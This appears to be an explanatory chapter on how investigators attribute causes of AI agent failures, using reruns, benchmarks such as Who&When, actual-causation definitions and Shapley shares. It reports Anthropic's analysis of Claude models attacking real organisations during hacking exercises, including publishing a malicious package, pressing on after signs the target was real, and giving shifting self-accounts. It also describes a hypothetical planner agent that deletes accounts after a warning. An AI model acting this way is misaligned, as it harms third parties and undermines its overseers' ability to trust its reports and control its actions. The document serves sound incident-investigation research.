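A remedy such as a safety lead or a monitor helps only if it addresses what went wrong. The deletion has several possible causes: a false memory note, an incomplete summary, an approval rule that allowed everything, and a planner's model that went ahead after a warning. The company could fix all of them, but it would still want to know which mattered most, and its customers may ask whether the model was at fault.

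Investigators have four main methods. They can read the log or ask the model afterwards for its own account. They can also experiment, either by rerunning the agent from a chosen step with one thing changed or by replacing a whole component.

### From logs to experiments

A log usually contains the input and output of each model call, along with the tool calls and their results. In the company's log, an investigator would find the false note in the planner's first input and the subscription status in the subagent's query results. But the investigator couldn't tell from the log which parts of an input made a difference. The planner's input contained the note, the summary and the employee's request, and its model might or might not have deleted the accounts if any one of them had been missing.

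An investigator can question the model by cutting the log off at a chosen step, adding a question and sampling an answer. Like the PocketOS agent's explanation, the answer comes from a later call and is weak evidence of what produced the earlier output. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Anthropic found that its models often gave a different account when asked "What's going on?" than when asked "Are you connected to the real internet?"

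In a rerun, as in the UK institute's replays of the Mythos 5 attack, the investigator edits the input at the chosen step and lets the agent continue. One weakness is that everything before that step stays in the input. If the agent has already taken ten harmful actions, it may continue because of them, and the edit will seem to matter less than it would have at the start.

Replacing a component for the whole run avoids that problem. The company could use a different model as the planner, or require approval for every deletion, and rerun the system from the employee's request. The two runs may diverge from the first step, so comparing them measures the component's total effect but doesn't show where in the run that effect arose.

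### Which agent and which step

Reading logs takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems trying to answer questions that required web searches and other tools. Three experts labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

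An error in a failed run is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would make the run succeed. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

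The experts applied this test by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels, and sometimes disagreed about these until they had discussed them. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to judge which mistake was the most serious.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models in three ways. They presented the whole log at once, presented it step by step until the model found a mistake, or repeatedly asked the model which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the logs of Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, the best accuracy for naming the step was 8.77%.

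Part of this difference arises because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. A random guess is right about 20% of the time with five agents and 2% of the time with 50 steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may appear many times in a log, so a model can also name the right agent after picking the wrong step.

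Newer methods do better, but they still identify the responsible agent more accurately than the step where the error occurred. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduced a method that traces how an error spreads from step to step, and compared it with earlier methods on Who&When. The gap was marked for every method. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, also gives credit for guesses within a fixed number of steps of the correct one, which is often close enough to show a programmer where to start reading.

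Researchers have also improved the labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that failed because of it. The labels therefore come from an experiment, which makes them much more reliable than an expert's judgement. But a run with one inserted error is simpler than the company's deletion, in which several things went wrong together.

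Even with inserted errors, a failure may not have a single right label. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. The benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to have contributed to a failure and also scores the reasons a model gives.

All of this concerns wrong answers, so it applies to violations of stated values only by analogy. A more basic limit is that Who&When requires the cause to be an agent at a step. The company's approval rule was not a step in the run, and the call that produced the memory note had ended three weeks before the log began. A method with a perfect score on such a benchmark would therefore not help the company find two of the four possible causes.

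### Anthropic's first diagnosis

Anthropic's own incidents show how a diagnosis can change when investigators look beyond the logs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise. The task was to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open.

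Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked the company in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Within an hour, 15 real systems had installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target and attacked other machines instead. It stopped when it recognised a real company.

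Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told something false, and their written reasoning mostly described the real internet as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop.

This was a reasonable first reading of the logs, but it relied heavily on the models' own reasoning. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had identified two faults in the models in addition to the operational failure: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

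Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) presents the evidence for both, calling the first "biased reasoning" and the second "recklessness". In it, Anthropic concedes that the July report should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### The same evidence in a different context

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet. It gave each tool result from the incident to a separate call to Mythos 5, without the rest of the run. These calls judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The weights and the evidence were the same, so the difference came from the surrounding text.

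This result rules out the simplest excuse for the model, that it could not tell, but it does not show that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and people deep in a project can also misread signs that an outsider would easily understand.

The company then paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250, it did so in only about 15%, and the figure later fell close to zero. The figure rose again to about 40% after the harness condensed the history for the second time. Even the model's stated beliefs therefore depended partly on how the harness managed its input.

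The answers also changed with the audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note. When it acknowledged possible harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model then withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. Answers that shift this much are poor evidence of what caused the attack, though the shifts support the finding of bias.

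Anthropic also used tools that turn a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated, one tool produced text indicating that the environment was real. But that tool can invent things, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

### Changing one thing at a time

The reruns gave the clearest evidence. Anthropic edited the record just before an important action, let the model continue, and had another model judge what it did. In longer reruns, another Claude model supplied the tool results. The table shows how often each model continued towards the real target.

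| Model | Change to the record | Reruns in which the model continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced by a fictional one | 100% |
| Research model | Reasoning began with a statement that the target was real | 0% |
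| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Domain record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

For Mythos 5, the signs of a real internet raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks, so this result is the strongest evidence against the July diagnosis. A flat statement that the host was real did stop the original plan, although in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The prospect of real harm therefore did affect Mythos 5's actions, but the model needed to be nearly certain that the target was real before it would stop.

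A single log can also make a model look better than it is. In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign. When the company reran the model from the same moment, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten turns, it would stop within 100 turns about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If whatever kept it going in one set of ten turns also kept it going in the next, it might never stop.

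Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so only signs that the model lacked permission made much difference. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

These three models ran in environments from the same supplier with the same kind of misconfiguration, but different changes stopped them. An investigator who tested only one might have wrongly concluded, for example, that models in general attack because they doubt the target is real.

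The timing of a change also mattered. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in Mythos 5's input, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three turns of its own activity followed the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A rule can therefore be present in the input, as the rule against deletion was for the company's planner, and still have much less effect within a few steps.

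### Replacing the model, the exit and the training

Anthropic also gave the same records to other models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to take the next step in about 23% of samples, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined every time. This difference suggests that the violation came from the model. But when the same test used the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never declined, which put it among the worst models in that situation.

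This kind of replacement has a weakness, since each new model inherited actions it might never have taken itself. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, where every run started from the beginning, the rates of severely harmful action were 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described something about the situation as fake, so the rates are a less reliable guide to how often any of these models would attack a real target.

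A part of the harness made as much difference as the model. The original setup gave the research model no clear way to end an exercise that had broken down. When Anthropic added a command for this, with no penalty for using it, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, illustrates the same point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. Attacking a machine it had not checked was reckless, but a working abort command would very probably have ended the run before the attack.

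The model's disposition also has causes. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions, one with early forms of tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and one without. Employees found the version without these tasks more usable, and the company released it. A later experiment started from a shared checkpoint partway through training and added more of the tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake, although it did not find a single root cause.

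An investigator who traces the attack to the weights can trace it one step further, to the people who chose which version to release. Someone who holds that builders and operators are the actors will do so.

### Why the environment and the model can both be causes

The July and September reports are compatible on what caused the damage, though they seem to disagree about whether the environment or the model was to blame. No real organisation would have suffered if the exercises had been sealed off from the internet, and the open connection would have done little harm if the model had stopped when it found signs of a real system. Both faults were necessary for the damage, so finding the second did not rule out the first as a cause.

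The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues instead that the incidents were a problem in the evaluation supply chain "rather than four independent model failures", because the same partner had built all four exercises. The shared partner is good evidence that the environment was a cause, but it is no evidence against the models also being a cause, since in every incident a model attacked something it had no permission to attack.

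The environment affects how much the incidents reveal about the models. Telling a model that it has no internet access gives it some reason to doubt later signs that it has access. Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a false description of the environment can mislead a model in a way that an instruction cannot. An attack after a clear instruction is stronger evidence that the model has a bad disposition.

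Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and had an interest in the result, though the September findings were less flattering than the July ones. It has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for an initial eight weeks with an option to extend. METR had listed no report on the incidents among its updates by 5 November 2026. Its October review of Anthropic's safety claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was a separate project that relied only on the company's own report.

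How much outside investigators can find depends on what they can access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. Experts with only the logs could have reached Anthropic's July conclusion, but they could not have run the tests that changed it.

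### Actual causation

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define what it means for one thing to have caused a particular event. The simplest test, often called the but-for test, is whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. The definition of a decisive error in Who&When is a version of this test.

The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same loss without the first. Suppose the company also has a nightly script that deletes any account on the subagent's list that still exists. The planner's command deletes the accounts in the afternoon, so none are left for the script to delete. Without the command, the script would have deleted the same accounts that night, so the but-for test wrongly implies that the command did not cause the loss.

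Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with such cases in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. In a simpler version that Halpern published in 2015, the fact X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some other facts that also happened, possibly none, such that if X had been different and those facts had stayed the same, the outcome would not have happened.
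3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the example, let C be 1 if the planner's command runs, N be 1 if the nightly script deletes the accounts, and D be 1 if the accounts are gone the next morning. The equations are

N = 1 − C

D = 1 if C = 1 or N = 1, and 0 otherwise

The actual values are C = 1, N = 0 and D = 1. Changing C to 0 makes N = 1, so D is still 1. But the second condition allows the investigator to hold N at its actual value of 0. Changing C to 0 then makes D = 0, so the command was an actual cause. The script was not an actual cause, because it deleted nothing.

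Under this definition, one event can have several causes, as Anthropic's reports imply, but the definition doesn't rank them. It also counts as causes things that nobody would mention in an investigation, such as the existence of the database. It applies to events whose equations are known, whereas an investigator who reruns an agent usually learns only that a change makes the violation more or less likely.

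### Sharing out a probability

Suppose the company tests three of the suspected causes on a practice database. M is the tendency of the planner's model to act on weak evidence, which the company removes by using a more careful model. P is the missing approval check, which it removes by requiring approval for mass deletions. S is the subagent's misleading summary, which it replaces with an accurate one. The company then measures how often each combination of M, P and S leads to an unauthorised deletion.

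| Faults present | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| M | 0.05 |
| P | 0 |
| S | 0 |
| M and P | 0.30 |
| M and S | 0.10 |
| P and S | 0.20 |
| M, P and S | 0.80 |

With all three faults present, removing M lowers the probability by 0.60, removing P by 0.70, and removing S by 0.50. These reductions add up to 1.80, more than the 0.80 to be explained, because the faults make one another worse and the reductions count these interactions more than once.

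In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing a group's gains among its members that avoids this problem. Here, the company adds the faults one at a time and records how much each raises the probability. That amount depends on the order in which the faults are added, so the company repeats the process for all six orders and averages the results for each fault.

| Order of adding | M adds | P adds | S adds |
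|---|---|---|---|
| M, P, S | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| M, S, P | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| P, M, S | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| P, S, M | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| S, M, P | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| S, P, M | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average | 0.283 | 0.308 | 0.208 |

The three averages are the Shapley shares, and they add up to 0.80. The same averaging gave the model 41% of the rise in the earlier example of two models in two harnesses.

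Calculating Shapley shares requires testing every combination of faults, which means eight combinations for three faults and 1,024 for ten. Small differences between shares can also be noise. The missing check's share is 0.025 larger than the model's, but with 100 runs per combination, the 95% interval for that difference would be about −0.03 to 0.08.

### Different baselines, different shares

Each share measures a fault relative to what the company replaced it with, and other reasonable replacements give different shares.

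Suppose the company argues that no business in its field requires approval for such commands, so the missing check was normal. It then compares only cases in which the check is missing. The probability is 0 with neither of the other faults, 0.30 with M alone, 0.20 with S alone, and 0.80 with both. The missing check, which had the largest share, now has none, while the model's share rises to 0.450 and the summary's to 0.350.

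Or suppose the company compares the planner's model with an even more careful replacement, which deletes the accounts 5% of the time, instead of 20%, when the other two faults are present. The share of the planner's model rises to 0.333 and the check's falls to 0.283, which reverses their order even though the planner's model has not changed.

The result also depends on how finely the company divides its system. Suppose two safeguards were missing, an approval rule and a limit on the database password, and either would have had the same effect as the check. Counting them separately gives each a share of 0.2125, or 0.425 together, and lowers the shares of the model and the summary.

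| Comparison | M | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.283 | 0.308 | 0.208 |
| Missing check treated as normal | 0.450 | None | 0.350 |
| More careful replacement model | 0.333 | 0.283 | 0.183 |
| Missing check counted as two | 0.221 | 0.425 | 0.154 |

The planner's model, the approval rule and the summary behave the same way in all four rows, and the probability with every fault present is always 0.80. A model's developer would presumably prefer the last row, and the company that left out the check would prefer the second. An investigator who publishes such shares should therefore state the baseline and explain why it suits the purpose.

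The company can decide what to fix from the table of probabilities, without the shares. Adding the check alone would cut violations from 80% to 10%, and correcting the summary as well would cut them to 5%. Adding the check and replacing the model would cut them to zero in this example, even with the bad summary.

### Shares of blame

The calculation uses no information about what anyone knew or could have done, so a share of 0.308 out of 0.80 should not be read as 38.5% of the blame. If an attacker had altered the subagent's summary, the eight probabilities and the summary's share would be the same, but most people would put nearly all the blame on the attacker.

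The problem is especially clear when a harm requires two faults. If a real organisation is harmed only when the network is open and the model is reckless, the Shapley method attributes exactly half the harm to each fault, whether the network was open because of an honest misunderstanding or because an engineer had ignored ten warnings.

Hana Chockler and Halpern separated these questions in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). In their account, a person's degree of blame depends on what they believed before acting and on what the action caused. By that standard, an engineer who removed the approval check after reading about the PocketOS deletion would deserve more blame than one who removed it a year earlier, although the missing check would have the same causal share in both cases.
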